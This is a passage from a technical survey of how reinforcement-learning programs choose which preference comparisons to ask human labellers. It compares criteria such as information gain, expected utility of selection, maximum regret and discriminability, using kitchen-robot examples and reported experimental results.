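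Even in a perfect simulator, training the candidate policies takes computing time. *Actively Learning Costly Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) argues that IDRL doesn't scale to tasks where training agents takes a lot of computation. An alternative that needs less computation is to estimate which states the best policy will visit and reduce the uncertainty about their rewards. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) presents one such method, SURE, for labellers who give the reward of a single state and action. It chooses the label that most reduces the squared uncertainty in the reward, averaged over the states and actions that the best policy is likely to visit.

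Such an average would rule out questions about falling down the stairs, but not questions about the cherry. Both good routes collect the cherry, and its value is more uncertain than the apple's or the corn's, so a rule based on likely visits would prioritize questions about it. Only a comparison between policies shows that the cherry's value doesn't affect the choice between the two routes.

### Reusing the learned reward

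A reward model that was good enough to find one policy may not be able to train another, even in the same environment. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) showed this on HalfCheetah in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. They learned a reward from simulated comparisons while a policy trained on it, then froze the reward and used it to train new policies from scratch. When they gave the original policy more training between rounds of labelling, with the same total number of comparisons, it performed better but the new policies performed worse.

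McKinney and colleagues think the labelled clips are the cause. In the runs with the most training, nearly all the clips showed good behaviour, so the reward model was trained on little of the clumsy movement that every new policy starts with. IDRL might have the same problem, because it also concentrates labels on what good policies do. McKinney and colleagues' experiments don't test this, since they chose pairs at random. The corridor results are somewhat reassuring, because IDRL's final policy there was trained on the finished reward model and had low regret.

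*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports better results when a program used comparisons to correct handwritten rewards. New policies trained on the corrected rewards came close to the best possible performance in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. But in the glucose task, performance got worse when a new policy trained for much longer than the policies used during the correction.

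A robot that has only compared the apple with the corn does badly if it is moved to a new grid where it must choose between the pear and the cherry. It knows nothing useful about that choice, and its expected regret is 1.44. If it had instead compared the pear with the cherry, the comparison selected by information gain about the whole reward, its expected regret would be 0.01, even though that comparison was useless in the first grid. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that IDRL may not be the best way to learn a reward that generalises, and suggest that future versions look for good policies over a range of environments.

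Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) do something similar for demonstrations in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. An expert's behaviour in one environment reveals only the parts of the reward that affect behaviour there, however many demonstrations the expert gives. Their program therefore chooses the environment for each new demonstration. It first cycles through all available environments to get a rough estimate of the reward. After that, it picks the environment where the best behaviour depends most strongly on parts of the reward that are still uncertain.

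After $n$ rounds, the worst regret in any of the available environments provably shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$, at a rate that doesn't depend on how many environments there are. The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the expert behaves almost optimally, with a known amount of randomness. In experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn an equally transferable reward.

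Comparisons are more flexible than demonstrations, because a labeller in the first grid can still say whether the pear is better than the cherry. If the program's candidates included policies for both grids, the pear and the cherry would no longer cancel out, and the program would choose questions about them as well as about the apple and the corn.

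## Other scores for a comparison's effect on the final policy

The designer ultimately wants a policy with a high return, and information about the difference between two policies is only one way to get it. A program can also score a comparison by how much the labeller's answer should raise the return, how much it would change the policy, or how serious a mistake it would prevent.

Suppose a kitchen robot can cook satay, pad thai or risotto. It assigns a 45% probability to its owner liking satay best, 45% to pad thai, and 10% to the owner being allergic to peanuts, which both of those dishes contain. The table shows the reward for each dish.

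| What might be true | Satay | Pad thai | Risotto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite is satay (45%) | 10 | 7 | 5 |
| Favourite is pad thai (45%) | 7 | 10 | 5 |
| Allergic to peanuts (10%) | −50 | −50 | 5 |

If the robot asks nothing, it should cook risotto, which has an expected return of 5, compared with 2.65 for either of the others. The expected regret of this choice is 4.5.

The robot can ask the owner to choose between two dishes, and the answers follow the Bradley–Terry model. Comparing satay with pad thai gives 0.65 bits of information about the reward, and comparing satay with risotto only 0.36. A robot that maximises information gain therefore asks about satay and pad thai, the choice it is least able to predict. But the answer gives no evidence about the allergy, so the robot will cook risotto whatever the owner says, and the expected regret stays at 4.5. Comparing satay with risotto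 would reduce the expected regret to 1.5, because an owner who picks the satay is almost certainly not allergic.

### The return of the option the labeller picks

Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, worked on ways to teach robot swarms from comparisons. Their program shows an expert one new trajectory at a time, and the expert compares it with the best one so far. To choose the new trajectory, they started from a criterion used in online recommendation, the *expected utility of selection*. It is the expected return of whichever option the labeller picks:

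$$\text{EUS}(x) = P(x \succ x^*)\,\mathbb{E}[R(x) \mid x \succ x^*] + P(x^* \succ x)\,\mathbb{E}[R(x^*) \mid x^* \succ x]$$

Here $x$ is the new trajectory and $x^*$ is the current best. In the kitchen, the score is 3.9 for satay against pad thai and 8.0 for satay against risotto. The first pair scores lower because neither dish is a good option for an allergic owner.

The criterion favours risky challengers. Suppose the current best has a known return of 5 and the labeller never errs. A challenger equally likely to be worth 4 or 7 scores 6, while one equally likely to be worth 1 or 9 scores 7, although its expected return is lower. If the riskier challenger turns out to be worth 1, the labeller rejects it and the current best is kept.

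Expected utility of selection is close to the expected value of information, which Christiano and colleagues later described as the ideal. The two can differ because the first assumes that the robot will use one of the two options it showed. After a comparison of satay with pad thai, the robot could still cook risotto, for a return of 5 instead of 3.9. Expected utility of selection also covers only the next decision, so it gives a low score to a question about two poor behaviours, even if the answer would help the robot find a good one later.

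Computing the score was difficult for Akrour and colleagues because their policies were neural networks with thousands of weights. A small change in the weights can completely change the behaviour, so preferences are hard to learn as a function of the weights. Their program instead learns preferences from a description of behaviour. It groups the robot's sensor and motor readings into clusters and represents a trajectory by the share of time it spends in each cluster. The reward is a weighted sum of these shares. This description requires no knowledge of the task, but finding network weights that produce a promising behaviour is hard, so the program approximates the score. It learned a competent policy from a couple of dozen rankings in two simulated tasks, driving an underpowered car up a hill and scheduling cancer treatment.

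### How much the answer would change the policy

Also in 2012, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli modelled uncertainty about the policy directly in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*. They assumed that the expert had a target policy in mind, and they tried to identify it with as few queries as possible. Each query shows short runs of two policies from the same starting state, and the expert says which run is better. The paper gives two methods for choosing the runs. On four benchmark problems, choosing queries actively could be much more efficient than choosing them at random.

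A belief about the target policy is enough to imitate it, but it contains no estimate of how bad a mistake would be. It also provides no reward for training a new policy if the environment changes.

Christian Daniel and colleagues proposed *expected policy divergence* in 2014, in work on learning rewards actively. It selects the query whose answer should change the current policy the most:

$$\text{EPD}(q) = \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[D(\pi_y, \pi)\big]$$

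where $\pi$ is the current policy, $\pi_y$ is the policy the program would adopt after answer $y$, and $D$ measures how differently they act. In the kitchen, comparing satay with pad thai scores zero, because the robot cooks risotto either way. Comparing satay with risotto would change the dish 84% of the time.

Computing the score exactly requires a new policy for every possible answer to every candidate query. With 1,000 candidates and two answers each, that is 2,000 policies to choose one query, so larger problems require approximations. The score also counts a change in behaviour regardless of its value, so it can favour a query about two nearly equal options, as a search for the best policy can. Both this score and maximum regret did worse than IDRL in Lindner and colleagues' small environments.

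### Maximum regret

Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, built the cost of a mistake into the score. Take two plausible reward functions, $r_1$ and $r_2$, with best trajectories $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$. If the robot acts on one of them and the other is true, it loses some return. The program asks about the two trajectories for which this loss is largest in both directions together, weighted by the probabilities of the two reward functions:

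$$P(r_1)\,P(r_2)\,\Big[\big(R_1(\xi_1) - R_1(\xi_2)\big) + \big(R_2(\xi_2) - R_2(\xi_1)\big)\Big]$$

This version, which uses differences, comes from *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024). The original version uses ratios, which can become extreme when the best possible return is close to zero.

For satay against pad thai, the score is $0.45 \times 0.45 \times (3 + 3)$, or 1.2. For satay against risotto, it is $0.45 \times 0.10 \times (5 + 55)$, or 2.7. Maximum regret therefore picks satay against risotto, where the robot is unlikely to make a mistake but the mistake would be very serious. Information gain picks satay against pad thai, where a mistake is much more likely but minor.

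Giving regret so much weight can also lead to a poor choice of question. Wilde and colleagues' program draws a set of reward functions at random and gives each the same starting probability. Every pair of reward functions then has the same weight, so the program first asks the question with the largest regret, however few of the reward functions include that danger. Suppose the robot has 100 equally likely reward functions and only one includes the allergy. The program would still compare a peanut dish with risotto, leaving an expected regret of 1.6, whereas comparing satay with pad thai, the pair with the highest information gain, would leave 0.7.

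Wilde and colleagues compared maximum regret with the information-gain method of Bıyık and colleagues in three simulations, where each simulated user answered ten questions. They measured how far the learned path's value fell below the best path's, relative to the best path's value.

In the standard driving task, which has four features, information gain found weights closer to the true ones than the other method did, but the resulting paths were about equally good. This is because many errors in the weights leave the path unchanged. In a separate test, 3,000 random sets of weights led to only a few distinct levels of path quality.

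Maximum regret did better on the larger problems. In a driving task with more features, three quarters of its runs were very close to the best path after eight questions, while information gain improved little after the sixth. In the last simulation, a mobile robot crossed a building with 18 areas that the user might want it to use or avoid. Maximum regret found the best path in nearly all runs after five questions, while information gain had an average error of about 15% after eight. Neither method learned the weights well in this task.

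Maximum regret also tends to produce easy questions, because it looks for paths with very different returns. The experiments used only simulated users. In the standard driving task, the user's average probability of choosing the better path was 94% under maximum regret and 84% under information gain. The gap was smaller in the larger driving task (96% against 92%), and both methods reached 99% in the building.

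The main practical requirement is a way to find the best trajectory for any reward function. The mobile robot had a planner that could do this quickly. In the driving tasks, the optimiser sometimes returned poor paths, so the researchers checked its results against a stored collection. When finding a good policy takes hours of training, doing so for even 200 sampled reward functions would take a lot of computation.

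### Guarding against the worst case

Maximum regret still uses probabilities. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, do without them. They consider cases where the feedback cannot identify the true reward and leaves a set $\mathcal{F}$ of reward functions that fit it equally well. The program chooses the policy, or other output, whose worst loss over that set is smallest. The loss it still risks is

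$$U(\mathcal{F}) = \min_{x}\, \max_{r \in \mathcal{F}}\, L(r, x)$$

where $L(r, x)$ is the loss from choosing $x$ if $r$ is the true reward.

The program picks the available query whose least helpful answer reduces $U$ the most. This reduction is a fall in the worst-case loss and doesn't involve entropy, although Lazzati and Metelli call it an information gain.

In the kitchen, risotto is the safest choice if the robot must commit to one dish, and $U$ is 5. Suppose the owner never errs. If the owner prefers satay to pad thai, pad thai can't be the favourite, but the allergy remains possible and $U$ stays at 5, so asking the owner to compare these two dishes scores zero. If the question is instead about satay and risotto, a preference for satay rules out the allergy and lowers $U$ to 3, while a preference for risotto confirms the allergy and lowers $U$ to 0. This question scores 2, the smaller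 of the two reductions.

The choice would be the same if the chance of an allergy were one in a million. A rule like this suits cases where nobody can assign sensible probabilities to the possible rewards, or where a rare mistake is unacceptable. But it can give many useful questions a score of zero, because one possible answer to each leaves the worst case unchanged.

Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm estimates how much better one policy is than another. If the remaining reward functions allow any difference in return from $m$ to $M$, the midpoint minimizes the largest possible error, which is then half the width of the range. In a small driving example with six pieces of simulated feedback, the range ran from −0.62 to 1.02. It included zero, so the feedback was not enough to determine which policy was better. The estimate was 0.20, with an error of at most 0.82, and the true difference was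 0.39. Using an arbitrary reward function from the set could have given an error of 1.64. The experiment did not involve choosing queries, so the query rule's practical value is unknown.

### Treating reward functions as equal when they lead to the same behaviour

Ellis and colleagues let the designer decide which differences between reward functions matter. The designer supplies a function $f(r, r')$ that is high when $r$ and $r'$ lead to similar behaviour. The program then chooses the query

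$$q^* = \arg\max_q \sum_y \frac{\mathbb{E}_{r, r'}\big[P(y \mid r, q)\,P(y \mid r', q)\,f(r, r')\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{r}\big[P(y \mid r, q)\big]}$$

where $r$ and $r'$ are independent draws from the current posterior. The formula gives the expected similarity between two reward functions drawn after the answer. A query scores well if the reward functions that remain plausible would lead to much the same behaviour, even if their parameters are still very uncertain.

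The program needs only samples from the current posterior, as in the two-term formula for information gain. Since $f$ doesn't depend on the query, the program can compute it once for each pair of samples and reuse it for every candidate. Plain information gain is the special case in which $f$ is the logarithm of the probability that the updated posterior gives to $r$.

The result depends heavily on $f$. Suppose that in the kitchen $f$ is 1 when two reward functions have the same best dish and 0 otherwise. The score is 0.75 for satay against pad thai and 0.51 for satay against risotto, so the program chooses the same useless comparison as it does with information gain. If $f$ is instead minus the return lost by acting on one reward function when the other is true, the scores are −5.6 and −3.4, and the program chooses satay against risotto. Counting how often two reward functions disagree is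 therefore not enough if some disagreements lose far more return than others. But computing the better $f$ requires finding the best behaviour for every sampled reward function, which Ellis and colleagues wanted to avoid.

They tested three measures of similarity:

- **Log-likelihood** is high when two reward functions predict the same answers to a chosen set of comparisons.
- **EPIC** is a distance that ignores certain changes to a reward function that cannot affect which policy is best.
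- **The ρ-projection** turns each reward function into a set of probabilities over chosen trajectories, with higher probabilities for higher rewards, and measures the distance between them.

The designer can take the comparisons or trajectories from the setting where the robot will use the reward, even if the questions come from a different setting. All three experiments involved a transfer between settings. One used artificial trajectories with 15 features, ten of which had a different distribution in the new setting. In another, a simulated robot arm learned where to hold a spoon to feed a patient, and the reward then had to work for a different model of arm. The third learned a reward for writing quality from comments on a Reddit forum for veterinary questions and tested it on a philosophy forum.

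The new criterion beat plain information gain in all three, by up to 85%. Choosing queries with the same measure later used to evaluate the result usually worked best. The exception was the writing task, where choosing by log-likelihood gave better results even under the ρ-projection.

Some of the advantage surely comes from knowing about the new setting, since plain information gain could not use that knowledge. Ellis and colleagues also measured how well the learned reward matched the true one, without training policies on it. Every experiment used simulated labellers, including the one with real comments. Extending the method to large neural reward models remains future work.

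### One number that decides a treatment

*Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (Giordani, Even and colleagues, October 2026) provides a cleaner test of what a comparison should give information about. It studies treatments that improve some symptoms and worsen others. A drug for Parkinson's disease, for instance, may reduce tremor but harm cognition. Clinicians compare two descriptions of a patient's condition without knowing which treatment led to each, and the program learns from their answers how to weigh the symptoms.

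For a patient with characteristics $x$, a single number decides between two treatments. It is the probability $\Psi_x$ that a clinician would prefer the outcome under the first treatment to the outcome under the second. The better choice is the first treatment if $\Psi_x$ is above one half and the second if it is below. The program picks the comparison with the highest information gain about this number, averaged over the patients who need treatment:

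$$q^* = \arg\max_q\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[I(\Psi_x;\, y \mid q)\big]$$

The idea is close to IDRL, with the two treatments in place of two policies. Giordani and colleagues model the value of an outcome with a Gaussian process and approximate $\Psi_x$ as a weighted sum of differences in value. The program can evaluate this sum without sampling from the posterior or refitting the model for each candidate.

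They tested it on 2,000 partly simulated patients, using data from a real Parkinson's study with 13 symptoms and complications. The program chose comparisons from a pool of 1.37 million, and a simulated clinician answered them. One of the alternatives, EPIG, chooses comparisons for the information they give about the clinician's answers for pairs of outcomes under the two treatments. It used the same patients and pairs as the new method, so the two differed only in what the information was about. The table gives the mean squared error in $\Psi_x$, multiplied by 1,000, after 80 comparisons.

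| Target of the information | Tiny treatment effect | Mild effect | Strong effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random comparisons) | 2.9 | 10.6 | 24.3 |
| The whole preference model | 1.3 | 8.7 | 18.3 |
| Answers about treatment outcomes (EPIG) | 1.1 | 5.3 | 6.6 |
| The number that decides the treatment | 1.3 | 2.4 | 1.3 |

With a mild effect, the resulting treatment decisions had about a quarter of the regret of decisions based on plain information gain, and a third of the regret of those based on EPIG. By 150 comparisons, EPIG had nearly caught up, with an error of 0.4 against 0.3, while plain information gain's error was still 1.7. Much of the benefit therefore comes from asking about outcomes the treatments actually produce, and the more precise target matters most when labels are few. When the two treatments had almost the same effect, all three active methods performed about equally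 well.

Like IDRL's choice of policies, the criterion depends only on how uncertain the number is, so it can waste questions on a decision that is already settled. The method also treats the estimated effects of the treatments as exact, and it models one average clinician even though real clinicians disagree. Giordani and colleagues warn that the learned preferences may be less accurate for groups that are rare among the target patients.

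### When the robot has to try a policy to know its effects

Computing any of these scores requires the program to predict what a policy will do. But a device that helps someone walk may affect each user differently, so the program has to run a policy on the user to learn its effects. In *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, Park and Collins (September 2026) train two models at once. The forward model predicts a policy's outcomes, such as the user's effort, and the reward model predicts how much the user values those outcomes. In each round, the user tries one new policy and compares it with the previous one.

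Under plain information gain, the program picks the policy whose predicted outcomes would make the most informative comparison. If the prediction is wrong, the user ends up making a different comparison, which may teach little. Park and Collins's score, called *Boundary Lookahead*, takes this into account. The program first collects a set $Z$ of policies for which it can't predict whether the user would prefer them to the last one tried. These policies lie near the *preference boundary*. Let $U(Z)$ be the average information that comparisons with them would provide. The score of a candidate policy $\pi$ is the expected fall in that average after the user has tried it:

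$$a(\pi) = U(Z) - \mathbb{E}_{o}\big[U(Z \mid o)\big]$$

Here $o$ stands for the measured outcomes and the user's answer, which update both models. A policy scores well if trying it would settle many uncertain comparisons, either by revealing what the user values or by improving the predictions of what policies do. The exact calculation is too slow, so the program considers a short list of candidates and approximates their outcomes.

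The researchers tested the method on 30 simulated users with eight outcomes each. To predict preferences with 10% error, Boundary Lookahead needed about 413 queries, plain information gain 563 and random choice 958. At two minutes per query, 413 queries would take a real user nearly 14 hours. Much of that effort goes into very close comparisons, and on a test set without them, about 50 queries were enough. As the number of outcomes grew, plain information gain lost its advantage and eventually needed more queries than random choice. Park and Collins think it concentrated its queries on parts of the outcome space where the reward functions disagreed only because there was little data.

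Better predictions did not always produce a better policy. After 1,000 queries, the final policies from Boundary Lookahead and plain information gain were about equally good when the program could choose any policy. This may be because the preference boundary depends on the last policy tried, which may not be close to the best one. But when the researchers reused the learned models under 210 different sets of restrictions on the device's settings, Boundary Lookahead came closest to the best allowed policy.

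## Which behaviours are compared, and whether people can judge them

The source of the pairs matters too, because a score can only be used to rank the pairs that a program generates. If the kitchen robot could offer its owner only satay and pad thai, every score would pick that comparison, and the robot would never find out about the allergy. A pair also provides little information if the labeller can't say which behaviour is better.

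### Where the pairs come from

The most obvious source of clips to compare is the policy in training. Christiano and colleagues cut theirs from its latest runs. Many later algorithms store past runs in a replay buffer and train on them repeatedly, so the buffer also holds behaviour from earlier versions of the policy. Programs that use a replay buffer often draw pairs from all of it.

Sometimes, as in a hospital, the only behaviours available to compare are in a fixed set of recordings. Scoring can only select from those recordings, which may not include the best behaviour. A program that can generate new trajectories can instead search for the two whose comparison would score highest, as Sadigh and colleagues did for simulated cars.

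### Questions about behaviour the policy has outgrown

A walking robot's replay buffer may still be full of early falls. The reward model has few labels for most of them, so its predictions about them are uncertain. A rule that selects uncertain comparisons may therefore give labellers two falls to compare long after the robot has learned to stay upright. In *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) argue that this explains why elaborate query selection often does little better than random choice.

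They first showed the problem with an agent crossing a square from one corner to the opposite one, using only eight comparisons. Most clips came from places the current policy no longer visited, whether the program chose them at random from the buffer or by disagreement between reward models. In larger tasks, they measured how probable the selected clips were under the current policy and found that those chosen by PEBBLE, a widely used 2021 method, were improbable.

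The remedy, QPA, draws pairs at random from the most recent trajectories, usually the last ten. It uses a single reward model and no uncertainty score. The table compares it with PEBBLE and SURF, which both select pairs by disagreement. SURF also adds labels generated by the reward model. The figures are average returns under the true reward.

| Task and number of comparisons | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA | Trained on the true reward |
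|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker walk, 100 | 389 | 611 | 803 | 949 |
| Cheetah run, 100 | 521 | 462 | 653 | 812 |
| Quadruped walk, 1,000 | 491 | 458 | 670 | 925 |
| Humanoid stand, 5,000 | 28 | 45 | 79 | 503 |

QPA scored higher on Walker walk with 60 comparisons (672) than PEBBLE did with 150 (571). Each task had only five runs, and their results varied widely. On three robot-arm tasks, QPA's lead over PEBBLE was small compared with this variation.

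QPA also draws half of its training experience from recent runs and cuts each labelled pair into 20 shorter ones. Even without these two changes, adding its recent queries to PEBBLE gave large improvements on three tasks, so the source of the pairs clearly matters. In *LEMUR* (2026), a method for learning from labellers with conflicting preferences, picking the most uncertain pairs from a pool ten times larger than needed gave only a modest improvement over random choice. The amount of behaviour in each clip mattered more.

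Hu and colleagues support their approach with a bound on how wrong the program can be about the returns of the current policy:

$$\text{average error in predicted return} \;\leq\; \frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma} + \delta$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the reward model's average error over the states and actions the policy visits, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $\delta$ is the error the learning algorithm adds. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and no added error, an average reward error of 0.01 per step can shift the predicted return by at most 1. The bound doesn't include errors on states and actions the policy never visits.

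This is a good argument for asking labellers about recent behaviour, but it applies only to evaluating the current policy. It doesn't show whether the policy would do better by trying new behaviour, for which the reward model may be badly wrong.

Hu and colleagues tested a simple form of exploration by drawing 20% or 50% of the pairs from the whole buffer, and performance fell. However, the older behaviour in a buffer is mostly worse, so the test is weak evidence about comparisons with behaviour that is different but also good. Staying too close to recent behaviour also had a drawback, as a buffer of five trajectories wasn't always better than one of ten, possibly because the clips in the smaller buffer were too alike.

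### Combining relevance with uncertainty

Age is a rough guide to relevance, since an old run may still resemble what the policy does today. Feng, Jiang and colleagues, in *DUO*, a paper from the 2025 AAAI conference, use probability instead. For each stored trajectory $\tau$, their program adds up the log probabilities that the current policy $\pi$ gives to the recorded actions:

$$O(\tau) = \sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

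It then calculates how many standard deviations this sum lies above the buffer's average. A trajectory two standard deviations above the average is twice as likely to supply clips as a trajectory one standard deviation above, and trajectories below the average supply none.

Three reward networks each predict the probability that the first clip wins in each resulting pair. The program drops every pair for which all three networks predict the same winner, and ranks the rest by the gap between the highest and lowest prediction. Predictions of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 have a gap of 0.6, while three predictions of 0.5 have a gap of zero. The program then groups pairs with similar differences in predicted reward and asks human labellers about one pair from each group.

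The agreement rule is crude. The program drops a pair with predictions of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.99 because they all favour the same clip, although the pair's information gain is 0.14 bits. It keeps a pair with predictions of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55, whose information gain is only 0.005 bits, though such a pair would rank low.

DUO did better than PEBBLE, SURF, QPA and two other methods on Walker walk and Quadruped walk, but slightly worse than QPA on Cheetah run. It led on three of four robot-arm tasks. On the fourth, all the methods performed about equally, but DUO needed only about 2,760 comparisons while the others used nearly their whole budget. QPA did slightly better than DUO when the simulated labeller made random mistakes. Removing any of DUO's three steps made the results worse, so uncertainty and variety seem to help once the pairs are relevant.

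One person, who already knew the task, also used each method to teach a four-legged robot to stand and wave a hind leg. After 150 answers, the robot trained with Feng and colleagues' method succeeded in all ten trials, while the one trained with PEBBLE hardly stood up. A test with one person is too small to support a general conclusion.

### Pairs that people can't judge

In a small test of QPA with real people, labellers could skip pairs they found hard, and the skipped pairs didn't count towards the total of 100. Skipping still takes time, so the labelling took longer than this total suggests.

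Mu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *CLARIFY*, measured how often selection methods produce pairs that a labeller can judge. They used fixed recordings and a simulated labeller that skipped a pair if the two returns were too close. Across four tasks, the labeller could judge only 13% to 32% of the pairs chosen by disagreement, compared with 36% to 50% for a plain reward model without an ensemble.

Disagreement between reward models is supposed to measure epistemic uncertainty, so choosing pairs by disagreement should avoid pairs that are equally good. In practice, the networks can be overconfident. If one network gives the first of two equally good clips a 90% chance of being preferred and another gives it 10%, the pair looks very informative even though the labeller can't choose between them.

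CLARIFY learns from the skipped pairs. It trains a network to place clips far from each other when people can tell them apart and close together when they can't. It then favours pairs at distances where people have often given clear answers, and uses disagreement to choose among them. This raised the share of clear pairs to between 47% and 76%.

Selecting only the clearest pairs lowered the success rate from 77.5% to 61.3% on a dial-turning task, and from 68.0% to 48.6% on a task that involves sweeping an object into a hole. Mu and colleagues think the clearest pairs were too similar to each other, so the labeller kept answering much the same question.

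CLARIFY was also tested with human labellers on a simulated walking robot, in three runs of 100 labels each. People gave a preference for 63% of CLARIFY's pairs, and those answers agreed with the true reward 87% of the time. For pairs chosen by disagreement, the figures were 53% and 67%. The trained policies had average returns of 421 with CLARIFY and 266 with disagreement. Hard pairs therefore led to more wrong answers as well as more skipped questions.

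### Building a pair to order

A program that can create its own pairs can also choose how different the two options are. Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, assume that people judge best when two options are neither nearly identical nor completely unlike. Their model treats the user's ideal as a point in space. If $d_A$ and $d_B$ are the squared distances from that ideal to options A and B, then

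$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\left(\frac{d_B - d_A}{\kappa\sqrt{d_A^2 + d_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\kappa$ sets the amount of noise. The denominator grows as the options move away from the ideal, which makes judgements of two remote options less reliable.

Suppose a robot's best guess is that its owner wants it to reach for a plate at 5 metres per second, but the owner's ideal is 6. The table shows the chance that the owner picks the better speed, with $\kappa = 0.5$. The last column uses the Bradley–Terry model, with minus the squared distance as the reward.

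| Speeds compared | New model | Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|
| 4.9 and 5.1 | 63% | 60% |
| 4 and 6 | 88% | 98% |
| 0 and 10 | 73% | Almost 100% |

Bradley–Terry predicts that the widest comparison is easiest to judge, while the new model predicts that the middle one is. A program that scores pairs by information gain will therefore choose very different pairs depending on which model it uses.

Info-Synth derives the pair almost directly, without scoring a long list of candidates. It centres the two options on the current best guess, places them along the direction in which that guess is most uncertain, and searches for the best distance between them.

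If only certain options exist, replacing each option in the designed pair with its nearest available match can produce a very different comparison. The program therefore looks for whole pairs that resemble the designed one and computes the information gain only for the closest. On a set of summaries of Reddit posts, this gave results comparable to scoring every pair and took much less time. Designed pairs also gave the best results in tests that tuned the controller of a simulated wheeled robot, although scoring a list of pairs sometimes did about as well.

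Nadagouda and colleagues didn't test whether people find distant options harder to compare. Building pairs is easiest when a few numbers determine the behaviour, as with a controller's settings. It is harder with a neural policy, which has thousands of weights or more and usually needs training before anyone can see what it does.

### Training policies that people can tell apart

Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues (2025), in *DAPPER*, train policies partly to make comparisons easier. They worked with ANYmal, a four-legged robot. In most methods, each version of a policy starts from the last one, so people see many pairs that look alike. DAPPER starts again from scratch in every round:

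1. Train a new policy on the current reward and add it to a store.
2. Ask ten questions, each comparing a run of the new policy with a run of a stored one. The labeller can answer that they can't decide.
3. Fit the reward model to the answers that express a preference. Fit a second network, the *discriminator*, to all the answers so far.

The discriminator predicts how likely a person is to be able to say which of two runs is better. This makes the "can't decide" answers useful, because they show what people can't judge. The discriminator also supplies part of the reward for the next policy:

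$$r = (1-\beta)\,R_H + \beta\,R_D, \qquad \beta = 0.6$$

$R_H$ is the reward learned from people's preferences. $R_D$ is the discriminator's average prediction for the new policy against each stored policy. A policy can earn reward by doing what people seem to want or by being easy to judge against the stored policies, and $R_D$, which rewards the latter, has the larger weight.

The discriminator also influences which stored policy $x$ appears in a question:

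$$P(x) \propto \exp\big(\alpha\, D(x, \text{new policy})\big), \qquad \alpha = 0.001$$

Since $D$ is a probability, the easiest policy to judge is at most 0.1% more likely to be selected than the hardest, so selection is practically random. DAPPER therefore gets its judgeable pairs almost entirely from how it trains policies. When the researchers raised $\alpha$, people could judge more of the pairs, but learning became less efficient because the same easy comparisons kept coming up.

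### What the robot experiments found

Kadokawa and colleagues first asked five people to compare 105 pairs of videos of the simulated robot. A reference video showed the ideal body height and tilt, and participants said which of two other videos was closer to it. To measure closeness, the researchers scaled each of the $n$ features to run from 0 to 1 and computed

$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\sum_{k=1}^{n} |f_k - f_k^*|$$

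where $f_k$ is the robot's value for a feature and $f_k^*$ is the ideal. A robot that stands 8 cm too high and tilts by 4 degrees has an error of 0.28.

When the two errors were nearly equal, participants couldn't decide in about 60% of cases. When the errors differed by more than 0.4, everyone could decide. The answers participants gave were more than 80% accurate at every level of difficulty.

A simulated labeller answered the questions in the main experiments. When the errors differed by less than a threshold of 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4, it couldn't decide between the policies. Otherwise, it always answered correctly. The real participants did better on close comparisons, answering a good share of them and usually getting them right. The experiments may therefore overstate the benefit of making policies easier to judge.

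DAPPER needed the fewest comparisons to produce a policy with an error below 0.02. At the highest threshold, a version without $R_D$ needed more than three times as many, and the standard method did not reach that error within 2,000 comparisons. DAPPER still needed hundreds of comparisons, about a tenth as many as earlier approaches. It kept an advantage even when the labeller could judge every pair, so some of the benefit must come from training each policy from scratch. At thresholds well above the human range, DAPPER also failed.

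Training from scratch took 12 to 13 minutes per round, while a person would need about 70 seconds to answer the ten questions. Even so, DAPPER reached the target in about half the total time of the fastest version of the standard method. It also learned faster than the alternatives when the target had four or six features instead of two, although the number of comparisons rose.

Another test used GPT-5 as the labeller and showed it three frames from each video. It was prompted to answer that it couldn't decide unless a statistical test showed a significant difference in height or tilt. It couldn't decide on 24% of DAPPER's pairs and 47% of the standard method's. On the remaining pairs, its answers were 85% accurate for DAPPER and 62% for the standard method. DAPPER's best policy had an error of 0.005, compared with 0.318 for the standard method's. The simulated labeller never made a mistake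 on the pairs it answered, so this result suggests that DAPPER can also learn from a labeller that makes some mistakes.

Finally, the researchers transferred policies for a crawling gait from simulation to a real ANYmal robot, which walked without further tuning. This test doesn't provide separate evidence about the choice of comparisons, because the policies had already learned the gait in simulation.

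### How this differs from information gain

Information gain also gives a low score to pairs nobody can judge, provided the program's model of the labeller is right. This approach infers how hard a pair is to judge from the predicted gap in reward. DAPPER learns the difficulty from people's answers, so in principle it can identify pairs whose behaviours differ in a way that matters but is hard to see.

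Another reason selecting strictly by the discriminator would work badly is that its score doesn't depend on whether the answer is already known. An easy pair gets a high score even if every plausible reward function already predicts the same winner, in which case the answer provides almost no information.

The larger difference is that information gain ranks existing pairs, while DAPPER trains new policies to compare. IDRL also trains new candidate policies, but it doesn't reward them for being easy to judge, as DAPPER does. Kadokawa and colleagues didn't test DAPPER against IDRL or any other method based on information gain, so we don't know which would need fewer comparisons.

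### What the discriminability term costs

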